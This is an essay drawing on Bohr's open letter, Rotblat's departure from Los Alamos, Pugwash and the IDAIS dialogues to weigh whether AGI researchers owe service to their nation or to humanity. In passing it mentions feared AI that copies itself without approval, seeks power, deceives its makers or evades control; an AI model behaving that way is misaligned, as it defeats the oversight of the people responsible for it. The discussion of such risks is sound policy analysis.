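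*J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023) includes the text of a talk about Bohr that Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, gave there in 1964. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr's first serious question was whether the bomb was really big enough, apparently meaning big enough to make nations think differently about war. Bohr was also sure that the alliance with the Soviet Union would not last into peacetime, and he expected an arms race unless somebody acted early.

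Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge Bohr knew, described Bohr's ideas to President Roosevelt and encouraged Bohr to take them to Churchill. The meeting with Churchill, on 16 May 1944, went very badly. The president of the Royal Society had worried beforehand that a busy prime minister would not follow Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". Churchill, who was preparing for D-Day, spent much of the time bickering with his own science adviser. Roosevelt was friendlier. He received a memorandum from Bohr dated 3 July, talked with him on 26 August, and promised to raise the matter with Churchill.

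Roosevelt and Churchill discussed Bohr's proposal in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* reproduces the note they initialled ("tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project). They refused to tell the world about the project and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to his science adviser that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

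Churchill's suspicion came mainly from a letter in which the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza had invited Bohr to Russia, though Bohr had written his polite refusal with the help of the British Secret Service. Roosevelt and Churchill also rejected a proposal that Bohr had not made. Oppenheimer explained that Bohr did not want to tell the world anything yet. He wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin about the future, with a public explanation only after the governments had agreed. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records a discussion with the President about Bohr later that week. Even Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, believed that Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that America and Britain would keep by controlling the bomb.

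Bohr tried again with a memorandum of 24 March 1945, but Roosevelt died in April and may never have read it. Bohr left America in June, a month before the first test. At Potsdam in July, President Truman casually told Stalin that he had a powerful new weapon, and the Allies' consultation with the Soviet Union went no further. On 17 May 1948, Bohr addressed a memorandum to the American Secretary of State, George Marshall, hoping he would announce at the United Nations that America was ready to do away with secrets, but Marshall did not. By 9 June 1950, when Bohr published the open letter, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and the United States had decided to develop a much larger one.

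### The argument for openness

Bohr quoted long passages from all three memoranda in the letter, so a reader can follow his argument as it developed over six years. He began with the American lead, which he expected to be short. The project had turned out smaller than anyone had expected, and the physicists kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material. By 1945 he thought that any great industrial country might soon be able to do the same. The advantage would shrink every year, so without an agreement on control, even a very large lead might be outweighed by a "perpetual menace to human security."

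An ordinary treaty would not remove the danger of atomic weapons, because a government could sign it and keep working on them in secret. Bohr concluded that governments would have to let international inspectors into all their large technical projects, including civilian factories. He knew this was a great deal to ask, and thought governments would agree only in return for a guarantee of common security.

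The two imaginary nations of the previous section help explain why openness matters. Suppose that they score points every year and have agreed to hold back, so that each gets 0. If B secretly breaks the agreement, it gets 3 points a year until A notices and starts racing too, after which both get −1 a year. If A notices after one year, B has lost its whole gain by the end of the fourth year, and from then on it is worse off than if it had kept the agreement. If A takes five years to notice, B stays ahead until the twentieth year. Inspection makes cheating a net loss by shortening the time in which B gains from it. This calculation fails if being one year ahead would give B a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals, because A could then never catch up.

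Bohr wanted the side with the lead to make the offer early. Governments could learn whether the others were sincere only by discussing what each would give up. He thought the first talks could begin without sharing technical secrets, because governments could ask one another what they would do if the physics, whose outline was common knowledge, led where it seemed to be leading. But if the leading side waited until its weapons were well advanced, the same proposal would look like "an attempt at coercion", and no great nation would accept it.

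By 1948 the early opportunity had passed, and Bohr argued that America should offer mutual openness even if the Soviet Union was likely to refuse. He thought a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause, and that the offer would strengthen everyone elsewhere who wanted cooperation. In the shorter version of his lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in December 1964, Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr once jokingly called the offer "another experimental arrangement". In quantum physics, what you observe depends on the apparatus you use. Bohr's joke implies that nobody could learn how Stalin would respond to candour by watching how he responded to secrecy.

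Hardly any of Bohr's argument requires a leader to value foreigners as much as her own citizens. Bohr told Roosevelt that a secret race would be bad for everyone, Americans included, which is close to Parfit's point about nations that each look after their own citizens. His cosmopolitanism is clearer in his insistence that no nation be shut out of the industrial benefits of atomic energy.

### What citing Bohr commits a researcher to

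During the war, Bohr served a national bomb project and did not warn the public. He had declined the first British invitation because he thought the bomb was impractical, but changed his mind when he learned otherwise. He took a lively interest in the technical work at Los Alamos, and wrote to Roosevelt that "the responsible statesmen alone" could judge what was politically possible. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), reproduced by Atomic Archive, Bush reported that he and General Groves, who commanded the bomb project, agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet.

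He did not campaign in public either. He published an article in *The Times* on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, which gave the essence of his views but did not mention his diplomacy. He then returned to private talks with statesmen until 1950. He refused to join the Stockholm Appeal, which called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, because he thought any approach had to start from a full exchange of information. According to Aaserud, he also decided not to sign the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which led to the Pugwash movement of scientists.

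The researcher in California cannot use Bohr as a precedent for turning down a national AGI project. He worked on the bomb project without obstructing it and kept its technical secrets, while telling two governments that their secrecy was a mistake. Following his example would mean joining the project and arguing from the inside.

The service argument doesn't fit Bohr either. He was a Dane on a British team that was helping to build an American bomb, so he was not repaying a debt to the state that had made his career possible. He joined while Hitler was still undefeated. After the war he went home and, by his own account, had no further connection with any secret atomic project.

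A researcher who would rather refuse can also point out that Bohr's approach failed. He spoke to Roosevelt and Churchill, who responded by investigating him, and he learned of the Hyde Park decision only later. Oppenheimer said that Bohr's real function for many people at Los Alamos was to make a macabre enterprise seem hopeful, and that his colleagues "wished very much to believe" him. His concerns spread among the project's physicists through long discussions (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Some of them may have kept working partly because they hoped for an open world that their leaders had already rejected, though it is hard to know whether anyone would have left without that hope. A researcher who joins an AGI project because its leaders talk about humanity should find out what those leaders have agreed to.

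Bohr also had a reason to join the bomb project that is weaker for AGI today. The project was secret, and he could not have written the July memorandum without first entering it. Anyone can now read that companies are trying to build AGI, and can write to a senator about it while working at a drug-design start-up. Working inside still helps, because outsiders don't know much about the strongest unreleased models, but people can also be heard from outside.

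### Stalin and the failed control plans

Oppenheimer admired Bohr but said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that an early offer would have changed history. Documents from Stalin's archive give some support to both Oppenheimer's pessimism and Bohr's view.

In 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, with a panel that included Oppenheimer, drafted a plan for international control of atomic energy. They deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Bohr was still unhappy with the draft because they had not made openness central to it. According to a history by OSTI, the US energy department's information office, Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, then added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations that no Security Council veto could block.

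The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. In December the United Nations commission approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption. In March 1945 Bohr had warned of more or less this situation, in which the only country with the bomb asked everyone else to accept its terms. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

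One episode supports Bohr's view that even a refused offer has effects. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose all inspection. Within a month Molotov had proposed permanent international inspection bodies, with Stalin's approval. Stalin gave up nothing in practice, and his physicists continued their work. But the American offer had embarrassed his government into accepting inspection in words, which is roughly the pressure Bohr was counting on.

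Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, told Moscow about the planned test and the plan to use the bomb on Japan. Yet according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Stalin did not understand how much the weapon would matter until after Nagasaki, when he told his chief physicist to ask for whatever he liked. So the secrecy that Roosevelt and Churchill insisted on at Hyde Park did not keep the project from Stalin, and a frank conversation would have given away less than they thought. But a solemn visit from Roosevelt's envoy in 1944 might also have shown Stalin how much the bomb mattered, and the Soviet crash programme might have begun a year earlier. Bohr never had a good answer to that risk, beyond his belief that the lead would not last anyway.

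Moscow also tried to exploit Bohr's ideals. In *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, the head of the secret police, Beria (1945), wrote that Bohr's well-known support for scientific exchange gave grounds for sending agents to Copenhagen. The agents pretended to be looking for laboratory equipment that the Germans had stolen, and in November 1945 they asked Bohr questions prepared by Soviet bomb physicists. Decades later, Pavel Sudoplatov, a former KGB officer, alleged that Bohr had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. In response, the Cold War International History Project (1994) published the original report on the approach. Beria's memo, if anything, counts against Sudoplatov's allegation, because agents do not usually need a cover story to visit a willing informant. But the memo does show why governments worry that rivals will use their openness to gather intelligence.

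### Velikhov opens the test site

In October 1985 a Soviet physics journal printed Bohr's open letter in Russian for the first time. Suvorov (1985), in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, praised Bohr's alarm but called his open world a naive dream, arguing that capitalists live by industrial secrets and only socialist countries could be open with one another. That same month, at a Copenhagen conference on Bohr's proposal, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov offered openness well beyond the socialist bloc. Velikhov, who advised the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, on arms control, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners put seismometers around its main nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan.

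Despite strong opposition in the Politburo, an American team was taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the site by July 1986, according to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). In August a congressman showed the first recording to the House of Representatives. The House voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviet Union kept up its own halt. The Senate agreed six years later. The treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, but only North Korea has tested since 1998, apart from disputed American claims about small Russian and Chinese tests.

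In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe later visits from their own experience. In 1987 Velikhov took Americans to a half-built radar in Siberia that the US government had called a breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach, and demolition began. In 1989 visitors to a laser site that the Pentagon had described as part of a secret missile-defence programme found only low-powered lasers. Openness thus exposed both a Soviet violation and an American exaggeration. That July a neutron detector on a helicopter picked up a warhead on a Soviet cruiser from 70 metres away, although American negotiators had insisted that checking for such weapons would be too intrusive.

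At a November 2025 conference in Copenhagen on the open letter, von Hippel said that these visits prove Bohr right. The Danish science minister, Egelund (2025), went further in *History proved him right*, saying that every major failure had come from secrecy, suspicion and fear. Velikhov's visits support the narrower conclusion that a government can open up before its rival does, since Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan. They also support the conclusion that opening up first can change votes in the rival's parliament.

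But Bohr wanted to prevent an arms race, whereas Velikhov helped wind one down after the two sides had built some 50,000 warheads between them. Bohr was also asking Roosevelt to bargain away a lead, while Gorbachev had no monopoly to give up. And openness lasts only as long as a government wants it. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), Matilde Kimer compares the transparency of the Gorbachev years to a window that slowly turned into one-way tinted glass.

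### The bomb and AGI compared

Bohr told the governments that inspection would be easy if inspectors had the right to look. He was relying on particular facts about the bomb, only some of which are true of AGI.

The plants that made uranium and plutonium for bombs were huge and had little other purpose. The data centres that train the most advanced AI are also huge, and they use so much electricity that inspectors could probably find most of them. But the same data centre can be used to train a new model one week and to answer customers' questions the next, so inspectors would need to see records of what the machines were doing. In 1979 instruments in Norway recorded a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan, but there is no equivalent signal when a model becomes dangerous.

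Bohr's strongest argument rested on the scarcity of bomb material. Stalin's spies could steal knowledge of the bomb, but his engineers still had to produce the plutonium, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which few companies can make, and this is why Chhabra's Senate testimony focused on chips and the machines that make them. Chips are less of a safeguard once a model is trained, because a thief who copies its weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

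Bohr also had few people to persuade. He needed Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin, and their governments owned what was needed to build the bomb. America and China lead in AI, but competing private companies do most of the work, and some publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to bind all these companies. The task is easier than Bohr's in one respect, because the existence of AGI projects is already public.

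Bohr also assumed that rivals would soon catch up. If the first country to build AGI gained a decisive advantage, its lead would not be temporary, and the first step of his argument would fail. Aschenbrenner's forecast that superintelligence could make existing arsenals obsolete within a few years suggests such an advantage is possible. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If rivals build AGI within a year or two of the first country, Bohr's reasoning applies with more force, because the menace would arrive sooner.

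At the Copenhagen conference Ole Wæver, a professor of international politics, argued that nobody can decide in advance whether openness makes the world safer, and that people have to ask of each technology, including AI, whether wider access increases the danger or transparency reduces it. For AGI, the answer may well differ between openness about facilities and intentions and publication of the technology itself. Bohr asked for both inspection and full access to scientific discoveries. This was an acceptable risk because knowledge without plutonium does not make a bomb. Publishing a powerful model's weights would give its abilities to anyone with enough chips, including groups that have signed no treaty.

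Velikhov's visits are a better guide for AGI than Bohr's letter. The Americans took seismic readings, inspected lasers and measured neutrons without anyone having to publish a warhead design. A similar arrangement might let foreign inspectors confirm how many chips a site holds, how large a model it is training, which safety tests the model has passed and who can give it orders, while the weights stay secret.

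Keeping the technology closed does hinder research. Isabelle Augenstein, who studies language-processing software, told the same conference that researchers now build on models that hardly anyone outside the companies knows much about, and that nobody can properly check results they can't reproduce. Inspectors would therefore need to run their own tests rather than rely on a company's summary.

Bohr's advice on timing applies almost unchanged to AGI. If the United States offered mutual inspection while the race was still close, it would be giving something up, and China could judge from the details whether the offer was serious. If it made the same offer after building AGI in secret, officials in Beijing would probably see it much as Molotov saw Baruch's plan.

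## Pugwash and the scientist who answers to humanity

On some mornings at Los Alamos, Niels Bohr came to the room of Joseph Rotblat, a younger physicist, to hear the BBC news. Sometimes he stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West. Bohr remained with the project until June 1945 and raised his concerns with presidents and prime ministers. Rotblat left six months earlier and later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met on the understanding that nobody spoke for a government.

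### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Rotblat was born in Warsaw and moved to the University of Liverpool in 1939. In a passage that The Independent printed, he wrote that he first tried to put the idea of a bomb out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". He came to accept the idea because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb and thought an Allied one would deter the Germans from using theirs.

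*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, describes how this reason stopped applying. In March 1944 General Groves came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was staying and remarked, in Rotblat's paraphrase, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and he felt that the project was a betrayal of an ally. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own project, and he asked to go home.

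Rotblat had accepted something close to the adversary premise of the service argument, and he left when it turned out to be false. He was a Pole on a British team at an American laboratory, so he was not abandoning his own country by leaving. Unlike most of his colleagues, he kept checking whether his reason for joining still held. A researcher who works on AGI to beat China could do the same by deciding in advance what news about Chinese progress would end her reason for staying.

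Many others had come to Los Alamos because of Germany, and Rotblat gives several reasons why they stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some put the debate off until peacetime because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

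Manhattan Project scientists who waited for the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 before raising concerns had only three weeks until the United States bombed Hiroshima. Anyone who plans to raise concerns about an AGI project only after it succeeds is counting on having more time than they did.

Rotblat is probably too hard on the majority. After he gave notice, he was not free to discuss his reasons with anyone, so he pieced his list together from earlier conversations and much later ones. A month before the test, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the Secretary of War a report on the consequences of using the bomb. Under Karp and Zamiska's authority premise, scientists should also let somebody else decide. Karp and Zamiska could say that the untroubled physicists behaved correctly, since voters had chosen Roosevelt and not the physicists.

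Rotblat's departure had no effect on the bomb. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat could easily refute it because the agents had made up conversations on particular dates, though he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted on silence. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland, who died in the Holocaust. His colleagues didn't know his real reason for leaving, so his example could not influence them.

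Rotblat gave up this line of physics for medical research. Forty years later he wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he "would not behave in the same way" again. He thought that people abandon their morality once a war begins, so scientists have to act before one does.

### An appeal to members of a species

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific produced a much larger explosion than expected, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone and killed one of the crew. Rotblat was among the scientists who disputed the British government's assurances that fallout was harmless, and this work brought him together with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. On 9 July 1955 Russell issued a manifesto also signed by Rotblat, eight other scientists and Albert Einstein, who had died that April.

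Russell and Einstein (1955) say in the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* that they are speaking as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". They ask readers to set aside their feelings about Communism, if they can, and to think of themselves only as members of a biological species that nobody wants to see disappear. They never argue that a foreigner counts as much as a compatriot, though their appeal sounds like moral cosmopolitanism. They argue that governments must now ask how to prevent a war instead of how to win one, because a war with hydrogen bombs would be a disaster for every side. A reader who cared only about Americans, or only about Russians, could accept all of this. They also complain that "mankind" is too vague a word to move people, and remind readers that the danger is to their own children and grandchildren.

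The manifesto is more cosmopolitan in how its signatories speak. They promise not to say a word that would appeal to one group rather than another, and they admit that most of them "are not neutral in feeling". So they thought a scientist could keep her loyalties and still address the world, as long as she made an argument that people with the opposite loyalties could also accept.

Russell and Einstein's argument has a gap. They say that banning hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because both sides would start making them again as soon as a war broke out, and if only one side did so it would inevitably win. On this account, a side with a monopoly could win, and war is ruinous for everyone only because the monopoly would not last. If the main danger of AGI is that a system escapes human control, a disaster that starts in California is also a disaster for Shanghai, and the manifesto's argument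 applies almost unchanged. But if AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, the leading country is like the only side with the bomb, and an appeal to self-interest gives it no reason to stop.

The manifesto also gives scientists a special job. Russell and Einstein had found that experts' opinions about nuclear war depended on how much they knew, not on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". People who know of a danger that others have missed ought to warn them. The argument for national service also treats rare knowledge as a source of duty, and Aschenbrenner's few hundred insiders are called to serve for much the same reason that Rotblat thought he had to speak. Rare knowledge can explain why scientists have a special duty, but it can't settle whether that duty is to serve their country or to warn humanity.

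### Invited as individuals

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the manifesto's call for a conference became an organisation. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton. They aimed to influence governments, keep a channel open between scientists, and educate the public.

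A small standing committee invited scientists as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Discussions were private so that people could try out ideas and drop them, but each conference ended with a public statement of findings and recommendations. The committee also sent the proceedings to heads of state. From 1958 it encouraged national groups, which reported on nuclear developments in their own countries, and by 1967 there were 22. Rotblat ran the organisation as its secretary until 1973, on what he called a shoestring budget. Money was short partly because the committee had cut its ties with Eaton, whose friendliness towards Moscow was damaging its reputation for neutrality.

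Pugwash's links to governments were informal but close. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger both attended. Diplomats call such meetings Track II diplomacy, meaning talks between people who hold no government position but can reach those who do. Rotblat, who had once walked out of a government project, was now running a back channel between governments. By 1967 he was pleased to describe Pugwash as a place to air ideas before governments took them up officially.

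### Two treaties

It is hard to say how much Pugwash achieved. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, notes that its meetings were private and that it has no archive of its own. But historians most often connect it with the 1963 treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. According to Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, Rubinson cites people closely involved in negotiating both treaties who gave Pugwash direct credit.

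In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, also wrote an assessment that credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including both of these. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found it in a Moscow archive and presents it in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023). But Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support for his group, so he had reason to overstate Pugwash's influence.

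Pugwash is only one of many possible explanations for the 1963 test ban treaty. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist von Hippel (2025) told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, giving the treaty as his first example. People had been frightened of fallout since the accident in the Pacific. The chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of some 11,000 scientists for a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* describes how Norman Cousins, an American editor, shuttled between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months before the negotiations and helped write the speech that won Khrushchev over. Pugwash scientists did help establish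 that fallout was dangerous, but it is difficult to show that the treaty would have failed without their conferences.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better case. Evangelista argues in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* that Pugwash changed Soviet policy, and Rani tests each step of that argument in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*.

American scientists had come to believe that missile defences were dangerous. If one side built them, the other's cheapest response would be to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm them. If both sides had them, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, because its defences would then face only the missiles that survived its attack. The idea that defending your own people could make them less safe was new to many Soviet scientists.

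There is good evidence that the Americans persuaded some of the Soviets. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but sympathetic by the end of the year, after more informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who had met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings, which came about through connections that Pugwash created when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss security.

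The evidence that Soviet scientists then influenced their own leaders is weaker. They could reach Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and his colleagues, but there is very little record of what they told them. Soviet officials did start to use the argument about stability, though they may only have been using the Americans' terms to get an agreement. The leadership also badly wanted an arms control success, and may have decided that missile defences would never work, in which case giving them up would have lost them nothing. Rani thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's view, that some Soviet leaders still believed in the technology and the scientists' warnings were crucial. A roughly even chance of having mattered that much to such a treaty is impressive for a few underfunded conferences, though it falls well short of proof.

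The Americans won the argument by persuading Soviet scientists that limits on missile defence were good for the Soviet Union, not by appealing to humanity. Japanese members, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, thought a peace resting on each side's power to destroy the other betrayed the manifesto.

### Who could speak as an individual

A defender of the service argument can reply that Pugwash put free countries at a disadvantage. An American physicist could publicly declare that she answered to humanity, but the Soviet state had chosen her counterpart and would punish him if he strayed. If scientists on only one side can put humanity first, their internationalism weakens only that side. In the example of two racing nations, the free country is then in its worst position, holding back while the other races.

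Historians have found considerable evidence for the premise. The Chinese Communist Party picked its delegates more for political reliability than for scientific knowledge, briefed them before each meeting and questioned them afterwards. The historian Gordon Barrett thinks that China attended partly to hide its nuclear ambitions, and it withdrew once it had tested a bomb in 1964. Soviet officials decided which Czechoslovak scientists could go. In 1969 the Czechoslovak group begged the standing committee not to discuss the Soviet invasion of their country, and when the committee refused, their participation ended. At least one Soviet participant was a KGB agent.

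John Krige, a historian of science who reviewed this research in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), replies that the Western delegates weren't independent either. The West German government relied on the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker to represent its interests. Wiesner could be trusted to express official Washington's views without coaching. In the early 1960s the State Department also barred some government advisers from private Pugwash talks with Soviet scientists.

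This fairly corrects the organisation's picture of itself, but it doesn't make the two sides equal. In 1957 eighteen leading West German scientists publicly declared that their country was better off without nuclear weapons and that they would not work on them. Chancellor Adenauer was furious and demanded that they sign a statement to help him save face. It is hard to imagine Chinese physicists doing the same in 1964.

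A better reply is that state control made the Soviet delegates useful for passing arguments to their government, even though they could not be relied on to say what they really thought. The Soviet government followed the meetings closely. When a scientist and a military official on the Soviet delegation disagreed about missile defence at a conference in 1967, the leadership noticed. Evangelista says in his 2023 lecture that Soviet scientists also had privileged access to the leaders, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups. An American who wanted an argument to reach the Politburo therefore had reason to welcome a delegate who would have to report every word.

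The objection is also wrong about what Pugwash asked of its Western members, who did not have to hand over secrets or leave their laboratories. The treaties connected with their work limited both superpowers. The objection is much stronger against a scientist who refuses to work on a weapon, because her refusal is not matched by one on the other side. Rotblat avoided that problem only because the Germans had already stopped working on a bomb.

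Krige's more fundamental point is that Hans Bethe, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, and Herbert York, who ran a laboratory that developed such weapons, probably felt as strong a moral obligation to counter Soviet aggression as Rotblat felt to oppose the bomb. They probably also wanted just as much to prevent a nuclear war. If so, a scientist can answer to humanity and still build the weapon, because loyalty to humanity determines whose interests she should count but not what would serve them.

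### AI scientists in Beijing, Venice and London

The closest current counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, computer scientists from Canada, China and the United States, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024) presents IDAIS as an exchange in the tradition of Pugwash. The signatories at a later meeting in Beijing also made the connection, recalling how scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War to avoid a nuclear catastrophe. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, each meeting has ended with a joint statement, as Pugwash conferences did.

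| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Bans on AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, or help to build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on checking both |
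| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and evades control | Mandatory safety tests, and red lines that an international body would help to verify |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Protection for critical infrastructure, stronger safeguards on the most advanced models, and better testing |

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that the signatories also predicted that, within a year, people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could carry out before.

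Most of the well-known participants are academics, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but unlike the early Pugwash delegates, some are building the technology they are worried about. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese companies, signed the Beijing statement. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Five months after the Shanghai meeting, Anthropic's head of national security told the Senate that AI companies should put American national security first. A researcher who believes the service argument could sign all of these statements, because the signatories asked governments and developers for common rules and did not promise to give up their own work.

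About half of the 32 signatories in Shanghai worked in China, and several were close to the state. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and two others came from a research academy under the industry ministry. A government-backed laboratory helped to host the meeting. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether officials brief such people beforehand, as they briefed the Pugwash delegates. But their connections make them plausible messengers, and their messages seem to be welcome. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic about the Beijing statement, according to IDAIS. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton also discussed safety with officials in private in July 2025.

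Chinese leaders have since begun to talk in similar terms. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of the most encouraging statements that MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the race, could find. The experts in DigiChina's *Forum* note that, as far as anyone knows, Xi had not mentioned this risk in connection with AI before. But they doubt that he means the same thing by it as Hinton does. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's remark, suggested a broader worry about preserving human judgement and power.

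The two governments also agreed on new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that in September the governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposed system is a little like the emergency agreements that the scientists had called for in Venice two years before.

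None of this shows that IDAIS caused anything. For the 1972 treaty, there is at least a delegate whom witnesses saw change his mind within a year. There is no equivalent person yet for IDAIS, and its most prominent Chinese scientist, Yao, was already convening the meetings. IDAIS also operates alongside more efforts of its kind than Pugwash did. Hass and Edelman (2026), in *From Geneva*, discuss an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that has run for seven years. Chinese scientists took part in the May 2026 meeting in Singapore that led to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a plan for safety research. Evangelista points out that contacts between Chinese and American scientists are now so common that any one set is less special, and he is not sure that Chinese scientists have the access to leaders that Soviet scientists had.

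If the scientists do influence policy, they may well do so on the London topics. Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to be able to shut down its power grid, and Lim and Kok found experts who think cooperation is possible on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Pugwash likewise made the most progress on missile defence because the Soviet scientists could present the argument at home as advice about their own country's safety.

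## AI company pledges to benefit all of humanity

The scientists who went to Pugwash spoke only for themselves, but some AI companies have pledged, as organisations, to benefit all of humanity. If such a pledge creates a real duty, a company already has a commitment to humanity when its government asks it to serve, and the researcher in California can tell her senior colleague that they both joined to benefit humanity. Otherwise, she has only the general duties she would have in any job.

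### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI has published the most detailed pledge. OpenAI (2025) told California's Attorney General that its founders set it up as a charity in 2015 because they thought a charity could best ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is still on its website.

"Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," OpenAI writes in its Charter. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must manage something for another person's benefit. A trustee who looks after an orphan's inheritance, for example, can't lend it cheaply to his brother out of affection. Read literally, the clause makes OpenAI a trustee for everyone alive, so it could not favor the American government at their expense.

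OpenAI also promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", with no exception for governments. A national AGI project that won a decisive advantage would concentrate power, so OpenAI would have to argue that the concentration was justified to join one without breaking its promise.

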